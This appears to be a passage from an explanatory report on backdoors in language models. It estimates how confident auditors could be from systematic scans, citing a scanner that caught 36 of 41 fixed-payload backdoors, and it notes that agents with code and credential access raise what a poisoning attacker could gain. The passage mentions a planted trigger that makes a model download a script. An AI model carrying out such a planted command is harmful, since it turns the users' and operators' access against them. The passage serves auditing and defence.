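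The lack of known cases would be stronger evidence if auditors searched systematically. If they scanned 100 widely used models with a tool that caught every backdoor and found none, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of widely used models had one. If the tool caught only 36 in 41, as Microsoft's scanner did for backdoors with fixed payloads, the limit would be about 3.4%. The researchers built those backdoors themselves, so the real limit would be higher. Developers of closed models would have to run the scans or let someone else do it.

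The record also covers a period when most models only answered questions. An attacker in 2023 who planted a command to download a script would have gained little, because few people had given a language model the ability to run it. Such an attacker could gain more now that agents have access to code and credentials, but text planted to target these agents may not yet have reached a finished model.
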